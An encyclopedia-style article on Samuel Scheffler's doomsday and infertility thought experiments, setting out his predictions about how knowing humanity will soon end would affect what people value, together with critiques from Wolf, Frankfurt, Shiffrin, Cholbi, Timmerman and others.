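# Samuel Scheffler's Doomsday Scenario: What It Would Mean to Know That Humanity Ends Soon After You Die

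## The thought experiment and the reactions Scheffler predicts

The doomsday scenario is a thought experiment about how much the future of humanity matters to people now alive. Samuel Scheffler, a moral and political philosopher at New York University, presented it in March 2012 in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Berkeley. In the published text, *The Afterlife* (2012), he asks the reader to suppose that you will live out a normal life span, but you know that a giant asteroid will hit and destroy the earth thirty days after your death. How would this knowledge affect your attitudes during the rest of your life? Scheffler predicts that most of us would react with dismay and lose interest in much of what we do. He infers that the survival of other people after our deaths matters to us a great deal, and in one respect more than our own survival.

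Scheffler's lectures became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which adds a third lecture (on death and immortality), commentaries by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny, and Scheffler's reply. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* mistakenly gives the interval as thirty years after the end of "our generation", rather than thirty days after your death. The difference matters because after thirty days the asteroid kills everyone you leave behind, whereas after thirty years many of them would have died of old age. The scenario is also unrelated to the probabilistic "doomsday argument". As *Scientific and Philosophical Challenges to Theism* (2008) summarises it, that argument holds that since we are among the first hundred billion or so humans, a very long future for the species is less probable than we would otherwise have thought.

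### The afterlife, valuing and "we"

Scheffler does not believe that anyone survives death as a conscious being. He uses "the afterlife" to mean the continued life of other human beings on earth after one's own death. When he needs to distinguish this from survival as usually understood, he calls the first the collective afterlife and the second the personal afterlife. He knows that humanity will die out some day, but he takes for granted, as he thinks most of us do, that human life will go on long after his own death. We seldom think about this assumption, and Scheffler uses the asteroid to remove it.

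Most of the predictions concern what people would go on valuing, and Scheffler means something fairly demanding by the word. Valuing a thing includes believing that it is valuable, but a person can believe that birdwatching is worthwhile and have no interest in birds. Valuing normally also involves being liable to a range of emotions about the thing, feeling that it merits those emotions, and treating facts about it as reasons for action when deciding what to do. A birdwatcher, for example, worries when developers threaten a marsh, thinks the worry appropriate, and sees a reason to write to the council. Scheffler admits that caring about something, or its mattering to us, differs from valuing it in ways that deserve attention elsewhere, but he uses the expressions interchangeably.

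The predictions are about what "we" would think and feel. On who counts as "we", Scheffler borrows a "wait-and-see" attitude from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held that someone who judges a thing valuable makes many claims at once, ranging from the claim that all mankind is disposed to value it to the claim that he himself is, and waits to see which of them hold up. Scheffler concedes more than Lewis at the outset, since he describes only his own attitudes and those of whoever shares them, however many people that turns out to be. This makes his claims hard to refute, because a reader who would feel no dismay is not part of the "we". How interesting the claims are depends on the size of the group, and Scheffler says only that the attitudes are common enough.

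Scheffler explicitly limits "we", in the first instance, to people who expect no personal afterlife, whom Srinivasan calls "good atheists" in *After the Meteor Strike*. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, has qualms about this usage and points out that it excludes a large portion of people from the start. At the end of the second lecture, Scheffler returns to believers. He thinks the end of life on earth might threaten them less, because they expect themselves and others to survive death, though even they would presumably lose interest in a project such as curing cancer. A related complaint, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that Scheffler draws his examples from recent novels and films, when much biblical teaching has treated the end of human life as possibly imminent. People who took that teaching literally are perhaps the closest historical parallel to people in the doomsday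 scenario, but many of them also expected a personal afterlife, so their conduct is poor evidence about the group Scheffler has in mind.

### What the case leaves open

Scheffler calls the thought experiment "crude and morbid". He does not say how you learned of the coming doomsday or whether anyone else knows, and he concedes that these details might affect your reactions. He also concedes the more serious problem that, however full the story, you would still have to guess your attitudes in circumstances remote from any you have known. Such guesses are of questionable reliability, and nobody can verify them. He replies only that some things may still seem relatively clear.

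Scheffler's evidence is thin because it comes from conversations, not a survey. In his *New York Times* essay *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, he reports that most people with whom he has discussed the case share his reaction. An essay from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, largely agrees with Scheffler's intuitions but warns that it is always dangerous for philosophers to rely on intuitions of this kind. Hiller goes further, arguing that how much people value future generations is an empirical question that philosophers ought to study with social scientists.

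The most important missing detail is probably how everyone else behaves. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines that the news gets out, almost everyone stops going to work, the economy collapses and people turn to violence to get necessities. That would be bad for you, but for reasons that have little to do with the future of humanity. Timmerman therefore stipulates that society holds together, and that people still tend to meet their moral obligations, look after their own interests and react to the news in whatever way is appropriate. Any dismay that remains is then about the extinction itself.

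Stipulating that society does not break down suits Timmerman's question, which is how people ought to react. It is a problem if the question is how they would react. If Scheffler is right that many people would stop seeing the point of their work, we would expect some social breakdown, so ruling it out assumes that the loss of interest stays within limits.

### Indifference, sums and dismay

Scheffler begins with two reactions that he thinks few of us would have. The first is complete indifference. He suggests that few people would say the collision doesn't matter to them because it comes after their death, doesn't hasten it and is something they will never experience. Some might, and IEET gives the example of Kirsten Dunst's character in the film *Melancholia*, who finds life fairly pointless anyway and so has little to lose.

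The nearest survey evidence comes from Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked two American samples (185 and 251 people) and one Chinese sample (143 people) whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample answered that it would be bad, between 21 and 27 per cent that it would be neither, and fewer than a tenth that it would be good. The majority answer fits Scheffler's prediction, although the quarter or so who answered "neither" are more than "few". But participants were judging an outcome, whereas Scheffler predicts how people would react to the prospect of it. Somebody could judge extinction neither good nor bad and still find the prospect hard to live with. Most participants also had in mind a catastrophe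 that kills all living humans, presumably including themselves, whereas Scheffler's asteroid would not shorten your life.

The second reaction Scheffler considers unlikely is to weigh the good and bad consequences. Humanity's end would mean the end of all joy, love, friendship, creativity and virtue, but also of all suffering, cruelty and injustice, including torture and genocide. Scheffler says it is at least not instantly clear that the losses outweigh the gains, so he does not think the calculation would be superfluous. But he predicts that few of us would even attempt it before deciding whether the news was unwelcome.

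Scheffler predicts that most of us would feel "profound dismay", a deliberate understatement and a placeholder for a range of more specific reactions. Many of these concern particular people and things, including institutions, practices and ways of life. We already grieve when someone we love dies suddenly or something we treasure is lost, and in the scenario we would face the prospect of every such loss at once. People ordinarily write wills, make bequests and take comfort in the hope that others will look after what they cared about, but in the scenario nobody could do so for longer than a month.

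Dismay at the deaths of people you love could obscure your other reactions. Everyone you love who is still alive on the thirtieth day will die suddenly and violently, and most of them will die early. That alone would horrify us, even if the rest of the world survived. Scheffler sets this reaction aside at first to make the others easier to see. He later turns to a variant, the infertility scenario, in which nobody dies early and humanity ends because no more children are born.

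### Which activities would seem less worth pursuing

Scheffler predicts that many of us would not only grieve over the coming collision but also find that many of our projects had become less important to us. He means three things by this. Our reasons for engaging in an activity might seem weaker or, at the limit, disappear. Our emotional investment might weaken, making us less eager to begin, less frustrated by obstacles, and less pleased when the work went well. And our belief that the activity was worthwhile might weaken or vanish. These changes correspond to elements of valuing, so a person who underwent all three in full would have stopped valuing the activity.

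Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer, which the asteroid threatens in two ways. First, even the best research today may be only a step towards a cure in the indeterminate future, if one comes at all, and the collision makes it much less likely that anyone will have time to find it. Second, even if a laboratory found the cure tomorrow, its value would lie mainly in the deaths and suffering it prevented, and it could prevent them only until the asteroid came. Scheffler generalizes that a project is especially vulnerable if either (a) its ultimate success may lie well in the future, or (b) its value derives from benefits to large numbers of people over a long period. Cancer research meets both conditions.

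How strongly either condition applies depends on the age of the person who receives the news, which Scheffler passes over. He writes that an immediate cure would bring its benefits for only a very short time, which is true if the researcher is eighty. But a researcher of thirty who will live to eighty-five has fifty-five years before the collision, long enough for a cure found in mid-career to save many patients, and might sensibly work harder than before. The prediction is safest for projects whose benefits would come only after everyone now alive has died. Scheffler states it with varying force. In the lectures he says the scientists' motivation "might well weaken substantially". When asked in a radio interview, NPR's *A Philosopher's 'Afterlife'* (2013), whether a cancer researcher would still find the work meaningful, he answers "Quite likely not."

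Scheffler finds it surprising that the researchers would stop if everyone else were going to die soon after them, since they now work quite cheerfully towards a cure that they do not expect to live to see. He grants that pursuing a goal one knows to be unachievable is irrational, so of course they would stop, but he replies that dismissing the example as trivial for that reason overlooks this contrast.

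Many other activities meet at least one of the two conditions: most research in science, technology and medicine, a good deal of social and political activism, efforts to build or reform institutions, the construction of buildings and infrastructure, and the protection of the environment. In the newspaper essay Scheffler adds an engineer who works on the earthquake safety of bridges and a carpenter who cares about building things to last. The carpenter can still finish a table within weeks, and it will serve its first owner perfectly well, but the asteroid will keep it from lasting.

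Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship. A novel or a work of history has no practical aim comparable to a cure, but its author usually writes for an audience, real or imagined, and in the doomsday scenario that audience would soon die. He says that historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists would "perhaps" carry on as before, "but the answer is not obvious." Timmerman illustrates this worry with a brilliant playwright who learns, halfway through writing a masterpiece, that soon after her death nobody will ever read, stage or enjoy a play again. Whether she would stop writing is a separate question from whether she would be right to stop.

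The issue is sharper for traditions, because Scheffler understands a tradition as a practice organised to preserve what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation. Some projects aim to sustain or enrich a tradition. Others do not have that aim but make sense only within a tradition, as the study of a liturgy might. The same holds for projects that people define by reference to a nation or community. Scheffler expects many of these projects to lose some of their appeal, especially those whose explicit aim depends on the tradition or group surviving in the long term, because the people engaged in them would know in advance that they must fail.

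Scheffler also predicts changes in ordinary life. Anyone who had a child under the doomsday scenario would know that the child would die no later than thirty days after the parent. Scheffler thinks people would probably want children less than they do now, and if so, they would also be less drawn to the many activities that go with raising them.

Scheffler supposes that pursuits aimed at personal comfort and pleasure would be least affected, though he adds that it is not altogether obvious what would be comforting or pleasant at such a time. Srinivasan summarises him as predicting that joy and happiness would evade us, which is stronger than anything he says about the asteroid and closer to his speculations about an infertile world. Even in the infertile world he allows exceptions. People in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would keep much of its importance and might gain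 some as a source of solace, although friends usually also share interests outside the friendship, and those might be fading. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never had any importance outside the game for the end of humanity to take away. But people may enjoy games as a relief from things that really matter, and Scheffler leaves open whether that relief would still appeal to them once so little else did.

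## What the dismay shows about what we value

Scheffler infers from the reactions he predicts that our values are nonexperientialist, nonconsequentialist and conservative. His argument for each is short, and critics have attacked all three.

### Experiences, our own and other people's

You will never experience the collision. If it still matters to you, then experientialism, the view that only our own experiences matter to us, is false of you. Scheffler notes that this supports what the philosopher Robert Nozick concluded in 1974 from the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they wanted. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them.

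An experientialist can object that you do experience distress at the thought of the collision, and that perhaps only this distress matters to you. Scheffler replies that the distress may well matter too, but that you would have nothing to be distressed about if the collision itself did not matter to you. This reply is a little too quick, since a spider can terrify someone who knows it is harmless. But people with a phobia usually think their fear is misplaced, whereas most of us would presumably think that the end of humanity merited dismay. On Scheffler's account, valuing something partly consists in feeling that your emotions about it are merited, so his reply works for anyone who does not think their own dismay is misplaced.

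Timmerman objects that someone who thinks only experiences are good could still be dismayed. Such a person may reasonably believe that humanity will last for a very long time and that future lives will be good on the whole. The news of the asteroid then means that the world will contain far less good than they expected, and they can regret that. Timmerman thinks this kind of regret can be appropriate even when nobody is worse off. He imagines a Planet X, where we have every reason to expect intelligent beings to appear in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. In 2030 we discover that a black hole will destroy the planet just before they emerge. Timmerman thinks we should not be indifferent to this, even though no existing person loses anything.

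Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, explains our dismay as sympathy for the last generation, who will see their projects fail, grieve for one another and perhaps die slowly. Imagining ourselves in their place horrifies us. Cholbi anticipates the question of why those people would be distressed, and answers that an early death would deprive them of good experiences. That answer is reasonable for the asteroid scenario but poor for the infertility scenario, in which nobody dies early. Timmerman's explanation covers both cases, because a world without future people has fewer good experiences in it however the existing people die.

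Both critics are defending the view that only experiences are good, whoever has them. Their objections don't refute Scheffler's conclusion that we care about something besides our own experiences, and Cholbi accepts it. But few people would have disputed that conclusion before they heard about the asteroid. Anyone who buys life insurance for their children's sake already cares about something they will never experience. In his review of the book, Peter Stone calls such conclusions "hardly startling" and says that only "a lunatic or a philosopher" would deny them.

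### Skipping the calculation

A consequentialist, in the sense relevant here, cares only that things turn out as well as possible overall. If we were all like this, we would have to weigh the asteroid's good and bad consequences before we knew whether it was bad news. Scheffler expects that few of us would do this, so he infers that we care about something other than the best consequences.

In a footnote, Scheffler considers two ways of reconciling the reaction with consequentialism. We might jump to the conclusion, perhaps wrongly, that the losses outweigh the gains. Or we might think human existence so valuable in itself that any future with people is better than any future without them. He finds neither very plausible, but he does not argue against them.

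The suggestion that we jump to a conclusion deserves more credit than Scheffler gives it. People often judge outcomes quickly. Someone who hears that a hospital has burned down will think it bad without first considering whether some of its doctors were cruel. Timmerman likewise suggests that people may assume life will contain more good than bad. He adds that even a committed consequentialist would probably be dismayed at once, since a theory that ranks outcomes need not require our feelings to depend only on the ranking. The best available outcome may still merit regret because it is bad in itself or worse than some other possible outcome. The only exceptions Timmerman suggests are consequentialists who are also anti-natalists, people who object to bringing new people into existence.

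Cholbi points out that Scheffler asks how we would feel about extinction but says little about what we should do to prevent it. Suppose the population is falling fast because the environment is deteriorating, and we can keep humanity going only by creating people whose lives will be barely worth living. Cholbi thinks any reasonable person would take into account how poor those lives would be. We might even decide it would be wrong to create these people just to keep our own values alive. That conclusion would be nonconsequentialist, but we would reach it by thinking about outcomes. Scheffler can accept all of this, because he claims only that consequences are not all we care about.

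The fact that we feel dismay without calculating whether extinction would be better on balance is poor evidence by itself that our values are nonconsequentialist, because people skip calculations whatever their values are. A better test, which Scheffler does not propose, would be to suppose that a sound calculation showed extinction to be slightly better on balance. If we still hoped that the asteroid would miss, and saw no mistake in hoping so, our values would be at least partly nonconsequentialist.

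### Wanting valued things to last

Scheffler attributes the dismay to what he calls our conservatism about value. He thinks there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to be preserved. After we die, only other people can preserve what we valued, and the asteroid would kill them.

Cholbi asks whether valuing a thing implies wanting to preserve it, or wanting to preserve it implies valuing it. Childhood looks like a counterexample to the first claim, since it may be a valuable stage of life, but it would be misguided to want to remain a child for ever. A person who says "I value this, but I don't want to preserve it" also doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "value". Cholbi finds the second claim more plausible, provided that valuing a thing can mean valuing it for the sake of something else. But the second claim is of little help to Scheffler,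 who has to get from the fact that we value things to our dismay at losing them. Cholbi's case against the first claim is not conclusive, however, because people who value childhood presumably want there to be children in the future, and Scheffler claimed only something close to a conceptual connection.

Cholbi also argues that a consequentialist can want to preserve things without being a conservative in Scheffler's sense. Such a person might want people to keep playing string quartets because the future performances would be good, and attach no importance to the link between past and future players. Scheffler thinks that link is part of what makes a tradition valuable.

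In her commentary on the lectures, summarised in the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), Seana Shiffrin asks whether we want to preserve the things we value or the practice of valuing. She argues that a simple conservatism cannot be right, because values change and some valuable things ought to end, including our own lives. Seeing newer values replace one's own can be hard, but it is not dispiriting in the way that doomsday is. Shiffrin suggests that we would be dismayed by the loss of the whole human practice of valuing and acting on reasons, and by valuable things disappearing "for no reason or for bad reasons". A later generation might have a good reason to give up a kind of theatre, such as having found a better one, whereas an asteroid would destroy both kinds for no reason.

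According to Cholbi, Scheffler's reply to Shiffrin "seems to backtrack" on how fundamental conservatism and the other two features are to our reactions. The lectures already leave room for some retreat, because Scheffler says there that it matters to us that human beings survive, even though we know that their values will change in ways we cannot anticipate and would not always welcome. People who wanted only to preserve what they now value would have less reason to care about such descendants.

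Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, doubts that the doomsday scenario supports Scheffler's claim that the existence of other people long after our deaths matters greatly to us. He suggests that Scheffler has underestimated the importance of a good ending. If so, we may be dismayed partly because humanity ends badly, not only because there will be no more people. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how people would react if humanity ended just as soon but well, for instance because everyone had freely decided to have no more children. Some people would probably still mind, but the dismay might be much weaker.

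Cholbi concludes that people who cared only about experiences and consequences, and were not conservative about value, would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity goes on. This does not refute Scheffler, who is describing attitudes that many of us have, not the only ones we could have. But it does mean our dismay cannot show which of these attitudes we have, since people with quite different values would be dismayed too.

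### The party one had to leave early

What the dismay shows about valuing might concern only the people we love. Scheffler asks why we want at least some of them to outlive us. One reason is that we don't want them to die early. Another is that we would rather not go through the grief and loneliness of losing them, although this means that they will go through it instead. A third is that, since we cannot avoid our own deaths, it is better to suffer all the separations at once, which Scheffler calls "the efficient organization of personal disaster".

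Scheffler thinks another reason for the dismay is our desire for what he calls a personalized relation to the future. If you die while your friends are still alive, your death interrupts your relationships with them. You can then imagine that you would still have a place in the world if you could return to it, because people there remember you and care about you. The future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. In the doomsday scenario, everyone else dies within a month of your death, and Scheffler thinks this makes the future seem alien and empty.

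Scheffler describes this desire without trying to show that it is rational. One might object that it is irrational, since the dead are just as dead whether or not their friends remember them, and the friends will die soon enough anyway. He replies that the desire involves no false belief or error of reasoning, and that the objection seems to assume that only our own experiences can matter to us. He also avoids making children central to the argument. Many parents satisfy the desire through their children, but people without children have it too and can satisfy it through other relationships.

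Cholbi doubts that everyone would feel this dismay. He draws on the philosopher Galen Strawson, who distinguishes people who see their lives as a continuing story from "Episodics", who have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. Cholbi thinks Scheffler's argument appeals to people of the first kind, who want others to carry on the story after they die. Episodics would presumably have no such wish, but they could still regret extinction because it made the world worse. Cholbi knows of no systematic studies of how common either outlook is.

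Friends usually outlive us by a few decades at most, whereas a nation or a religious community may last for centuries. Scheffler thinks this is partly why people care whether such groups survive, sometimes almost as much as they care whether their loved ones do. Even if nobody in the group remembers you in two hundred years, you can still think you would be at home there. Traditions do something similar for our values, since people who take part in one can think of themselves as looking after values that will later belong to others. In practice, communities and traditions overlap, because a tradition needs a community to keep it going and a community usually shares values.

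This might suggest that we care only about the survival of our own people. *Motivating future-oriented actions* (Westerink 2020), a master's thesis on Scheffler's work, discusses such a challenge, based on Avner De-Shalit's argument that we care about the survival of our own community and not that of humanity as a whole. Scheffler's first answer is that cancer research would seem less worthwhile in the doomsday scenario, although it has no obvious connection with the researcher's family or nation. His second answer is the infertility scenario.

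### The infertility scenario

Scheffler takes this scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), which is set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. Humanity will die out with the last generation, but everyone alive can expect a normal life span. If we would still find this prospect horrifying, it cannot be because our loved ones would die early.

Scheffler is interested in the world James describes before anyone discovers the unexpected pregnancy at the center of the novel's plot. Britain's authoritarian government has largely avoided the anarchy found elsewhere. It has won some popular support by promising freedom from fear, want and boredom, though boredom proves hard to prevent. Even sex has lost much of its appeal, and the government opens national porn shops to revive interest, hoping that the infertility may be temporary. Theo Faron, an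 Oxford don who narrates part of the book, recalls that suicides increased once people accepted that the infertility was permanent, and that most of the survivors became listless and depressed. Only people with too little imagination or too much egotism escape this. Theo still tries to enjoy books, music, food, wine and nature, but he seldom succeeds.

Scheffler grants that novelists and film-makers have no special authority on how people would behave. He needs only the core of James's picture, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. The conjecture is that people who knew humanity was about to disappear would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He finds it plausible and asks the reader to assume it.

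Hiller doubts that the novel and the film support the conclusion Scheffler draws from them. In the novel, society breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age, when nobody younger will be there to look after them. In the film, factions go on fighting after a child is born, so the lack of future generations may not be the main cause of the violence. These details weaken the story as evidence about social collapse, but hoarding does not explain why Faron can no longer enjoy his books. In a review of the book, Berel Dov Lerner suggests that people in an infertile world might not despair at all, because people turn to religion when reason gives them no hope.

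The infertility scenario is less successful at separating concern for humanity from concern for particular groups. Every nation and tradition would die out along with the species, as Scheffler acknowledges, so someone who cared only about the future of Wales would be just as distressed as someone who cared about humanity. A footnote in the lectures mentions a case that might help, which the newspaper columnist David Brooks imagined in 2009, where a freak solar event sterilizes half the world's population. If that half included everyone in Wales, a Welsh person could compare the loss of their own nation's future with the loss of everyone's. Scheffler does not use the case this way, and relies instead on the thought that the end of humanity as such would obviously affect us.

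Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, reads Scheffler as arguing that the prospect of humanity's end should affect us mainly because our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the well-being of later people. Metz agrees that we can reasonably care more about an unidentifiable future humanity than about ourselves, but he thinks our attachment to humanity explains this better than any contribution we make to it. This view has the advantage of also covering people whose work will make no difference to anyone in the future.

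### Would other persons do as well?

Many philosophers think that members of another species could in principle be persons. In a long footnote, Scheffler supposes that human beings are about to disappear, but that a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge on earth at the same time. If this would fully restore our confidence in what we do, perhaps we care about the survival of persons and not of human beings in particular. Or perhaps we care only that somebody shares our values and continues our traditions. In that case, nonhuman persons who shared our values might restore our confidence just as well as human beings would, and human beings who didn't share those values wouldn't restore it.

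Scheffler thinks these are empirical questions and extremely hard to answer. He believes most of us hope future generations will share our most important values, but also want humanity to survive for reasons beyond this hope. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem just as good. In his later reply to the commentators, which Lerner quotes, he concedes that humanity's survival might not be enough for us if we thought our human successors would be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved".

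Shiffrin is more willing to accept a substitute for humanity. According to the same reading notes, she would find humanity's end less troubling if another rational species came afterwards and appreciated what we valued and why.

Scheffler doubts that the new species would be a good substitute for human beings, partly because he thinks it could not give us a personalized relation to the future. Human beings born a thousand years from now will not remember us either, but they will be connected to us by a long series of people, each of whom learned from older ones. The species in Scheffler's example appears suddenly and has no such connection. If it had lived alongside human beings for centuries, learned their languages and taken over their libraries, it would be much less like a gathering of strangers, and Scheffler would have less reason for his doubt.

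## Whether our activities would lose their value

A historian in the infertility scenario who lost interest in history might be right that the work was no longer worth doing, or might just be depressed. The afterlife conjecture predicts only that people would lose confidence and interest in many of their activities, not that they would be right to, so it covers both cases. Scheffler assumes the conjecture is true without testing it, and his later conclusions depend on it.

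### Evidence for the conjecture

Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. Coleman and colleagues surveyed people about whether extinction would be bad, not about whether they would still see the point of their work. PsyPost describes a study in which people who believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to end-of-the-world scenarios. This fits Scheffler's guess that the end of life on earth would threaten believers less, though people who accept that the world will end may still lose their motivation.

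The closest thing to behavioural evidence comes from a video game. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 270 million records of player activity from a trial of the online role-playing game ArcheAge. All player data would disappear when the trial ended. In the last days, players completed far fewer quests and largely stopped developing their characters. Their behaviour did not otherwise change in general, although a few outliers became more likely to kill other players' characters.

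The game is a poor model of the doomsday scenario, although the drop in effort looks like what Scheffler predicts. The players' own characters disappeared along with the world, and a stronger character is mainly useful in later play, so even a player who cared nothing about the future of ArcheAge would have had the same reason to stop.

### The argument from the drug

Scheffler distinguishes three ways in which what matters might depend on the collective afterlife. The attitudinal dependency thesis is that many things would matter less to us if we stopped believing that humanity would outlive us. The evaluative dependency thesis is that things are valuable only if humanity actually will outlive us. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we are justified in attaching importance to things only if humanity will in fact outlive us. The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about attitudes,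 so it directly supports only the attitudinal thesis.

Scheffler argues that we nevertheless tacitly accept the other two. He starts with why people would lose interest. A mineral deficiency might make you lose interest in your work, but you wouldn't think it made the work less worthwhile. He thinks you would, however, see the approaching end of humanity as a reason to believe that your work had less value.

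Now suppose someone offers you a drug that will make you falsely believe that humanity will survive. Before taking it, you would expect the drug to make you think your work was valuable again, but not to make your work valuable. This suggests that you take the value of your work to depend on whether humanity survives, whatever you believe, which is the evaluative thesis.

To support the justificatory thesis, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to make things matter to you again, either by restoring humanity's future, along with your justified belief in it, or by giving you the drug. He expects that we would not regard these as equally good. If you took the drug, your activities would matter to you again, but you would be mistaken to attach importance to them.

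The being's offer is an imperfect test because most of us want humanity to survive anyway, so we would prefer the first option even if we thought our activities were just as valuable without a human future. The simpler version of the case avoids this problem, because you only have to say what you would expect the drug to do. But it still assumes that people who lose interest in an activity also come to think it less valuable. According to the reading notes *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), Frankfurt rejects Scheffler's view that valuing a thing partly consists in believing it valuable. If Frankfurt is right, people could stop caring about their work without changing their minds about its worth, and their loss of interest would be weak evidence about whether they accept the evaluative thesis.

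Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only what we tacitly believe, and Scheffler says that we could be wrong. He doesn't find it plausible that we are wrong about cancer research, or about projects meant to secure the future of a community or tradition. He is less certain about intellectual work. Suppose that a historian facing the end of humanity lost confidence in the value of planned research on Bulgarian military history. The historian might be making a mistake, since the research was as valuable as ever, or might have discovered that the value of such research depends on its place in an ongoing human history. Scheffler sees some appeal in both answers but is tempted by the second.

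The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, thinks Scheffler is committed to more than this suggests. In much of his discussion, Scheffler treats our demoralization as a reasonable response to the facts, not just a typical one. He also writes that the idea of anything mattering can keep "a secure place" in our thinking only if humanity has a future. Johnston points out that this claim requires humanity to actually have a future, while the attitudinal thesis requires only that we believe it does.

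### What would still matter

Scheffler thinks that relief from severe pain would still matter, as would friendship, largely, and the collective afterlife itself. If people in an infertile world despair because nobody will come after them, the existence of later generations still matters to them. Its importance therefore doesn't depend on whether people believe there will be later generations, or on whether there will be any.

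Relief from pain would still matter because it is so important. Games are an exception for a different reason, which is that success in a game never mattered outside it. Scheffler suggests that if people in an infertile world did go on playing, they might welcome games as a substitute for serious concerns, much as the people in James's novel lavish attention on dolls and pets because there are no babies.

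Scheffler suggests that even activities that don't seem to need a later generation, such as reading a good novel, understanding quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal, might not be as rewarding to people who knew that humanity was about to end. We think of these activities as parts of a good human life, he argues, and our idea of a human life may assume that it has a place in a long chain of lives and generations. He presents this only as a possibility, and it is more convincing for the novel than for the meal.

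### Wolf and Frankfurt on carrying on

In *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf agrees with Scheffler that our confidence in humanity's survival plays an enormous part in how we understand our activities. But she doubts that artists and scholars would generally stop working, since many of them hope only to make a small contribution to their own generation. She also thinks that comforting and caring for other people would remain meaningful. She expects people in the doomsday scenario to lead unhappy but meaningful lives. The news would disorient them at first, but she sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it" and go on trying to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

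This is partly a prediction and partly a view about what would be reasonable. One can cite Scheffler against the prediction. He thinks people who grow up knowing that they belong to the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start, even though they would have no shock to recover from. Wolf could accept this and still maintain that they were wrong to lack confidence. Ancient Stoics and Epicureans described good lives that consisted largely of virtue or tranquillity, and someone could live either way without successors. People in an infertile world might value different things from us, and have good reason to.

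Frankfurt's objection concerns things we value for their own sake, such as music and friendship. He adds that an artist may find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting even if nobody will be around to admire it for long. He thinks even medical research could be worth doing for its own sake. He also suggests that losing the future might have the advantage of making us concentrate on the value our activities have in themselves.

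Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that valuing an activity is different from being moved to do more of it. He imagines Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will cover the island soon after his death and before anyone finds it. Altshuler suspects that most of us, in his place, would not write a response to Scheffler, even if we found the question interesting in itself. Writing philosophy is hard work, and the satisfaction usually comes from writing it for an audience.

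But a philosopher would lose more on the island than in the doomsday scenario, where he would have readers for the rest of his life. Altshuler anticipates this and suggests that we need later readers too, because only continuing approval can show that our work is good and not just fashionable. This may explain why some people would stop writing, but it doesn't show that the writing would have lost its value. Altshuler's own example suggests that it wouldn't, since his reluctant philosopher still believes that philosophy is worth doing. His reply therefore supports the attitudinal thesis much more than the evaluative one.

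### The ice sculpture and the search for other projects

Timmerman offers a case in which the audience stays the same. A gallery hires an artist, Alice, to carve an elaborate ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While carving it, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and appreciate it in the same way and to the same degree as she expected. Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to conclude that her work had become less valuable because nobody would carry on the tradition of sculpting, though he accepts that reasonable people may disagree.

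Timmerman's sculpture example counts strongly against the evaluative thesis, at least for work that was never meant to last, but it doesn't count against the attitudinal thesis, because Timmerman stipulates that the guests enjoy the sculpture as much as they would have otherwise. If the afterlife conjecture is true, some guests who know that humanity will soon end may enjoy it less.

Timmerman accepts that projects whose main beneficiaries are future people would lose much of their value, but he argues that people could make up the loss by doing other things. Suppose that a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a total value of *n*, and then learns that there will be no future generations. Her research will now add less to that total than she thought. If she takes up new projects that bring the total back to *n* or more, she has made up the loss, and the lack of a collective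 afterlife has not been bad for her overall. Timmerman limits the claim to cases in which most people have many years left and the population starts at about its present size.

He gives four reasons for thinking that most people could find such projects:

- Most people's work is mainly for the benefit of people who already exist. This seems to be true of the most common jobs in every income bracket.
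- The news would create new kinds of worthwhile work. People would need more therapists, for example, and advisers to help them find new careers.
- People could stop making sacrifices for later generations. They could drive inefficient cars, fly wherever they liked and use up the earth's resources for their own comfort.
- There is already plenty of valuable work to do, above all in fighting global poverty. A researcher who leaves a cancer laboratory can usually be replaced, whereas someone who gives a good part of their income to effective charities may save hundreds of lives.

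The third reason depends on Timmerman's extra assumption that all sentient life on earth dies out with the last human being. Without that assumption, people would still have reasons to look after the environment. Altshuler observes, for example, that protecting the African rhino from human beings might become more urgent in an infertile world, since the job would have a clear end.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth reason. A donor who saves a child from malaria benefits that child whether or not humanity has a future, although in the infertility scenario there would be no children left to save after about eighteen years. Adults would still need food and medical care, so there would be plenty of useful work for a long time. But according to Timmerman, Scheffler has expressed doubt that people would take up comparably meaningful alternatives. Timmerman replies that they ought to, whether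 or not they would.

Timmerman thinks people could fittingly lament the lack of a collective afterlife even if their lives were no worse overall. One reason is that the world would contain less good than they had expected. The other is that some people have built their lives around a good they will now never have. Someone who wanted children may have turned down jobs and chosen a partner and a place to live with a family in mind. Even if this person goes on to have an equally good life, it won't be the one they wanted, and their sacrifices will have been for nothing.

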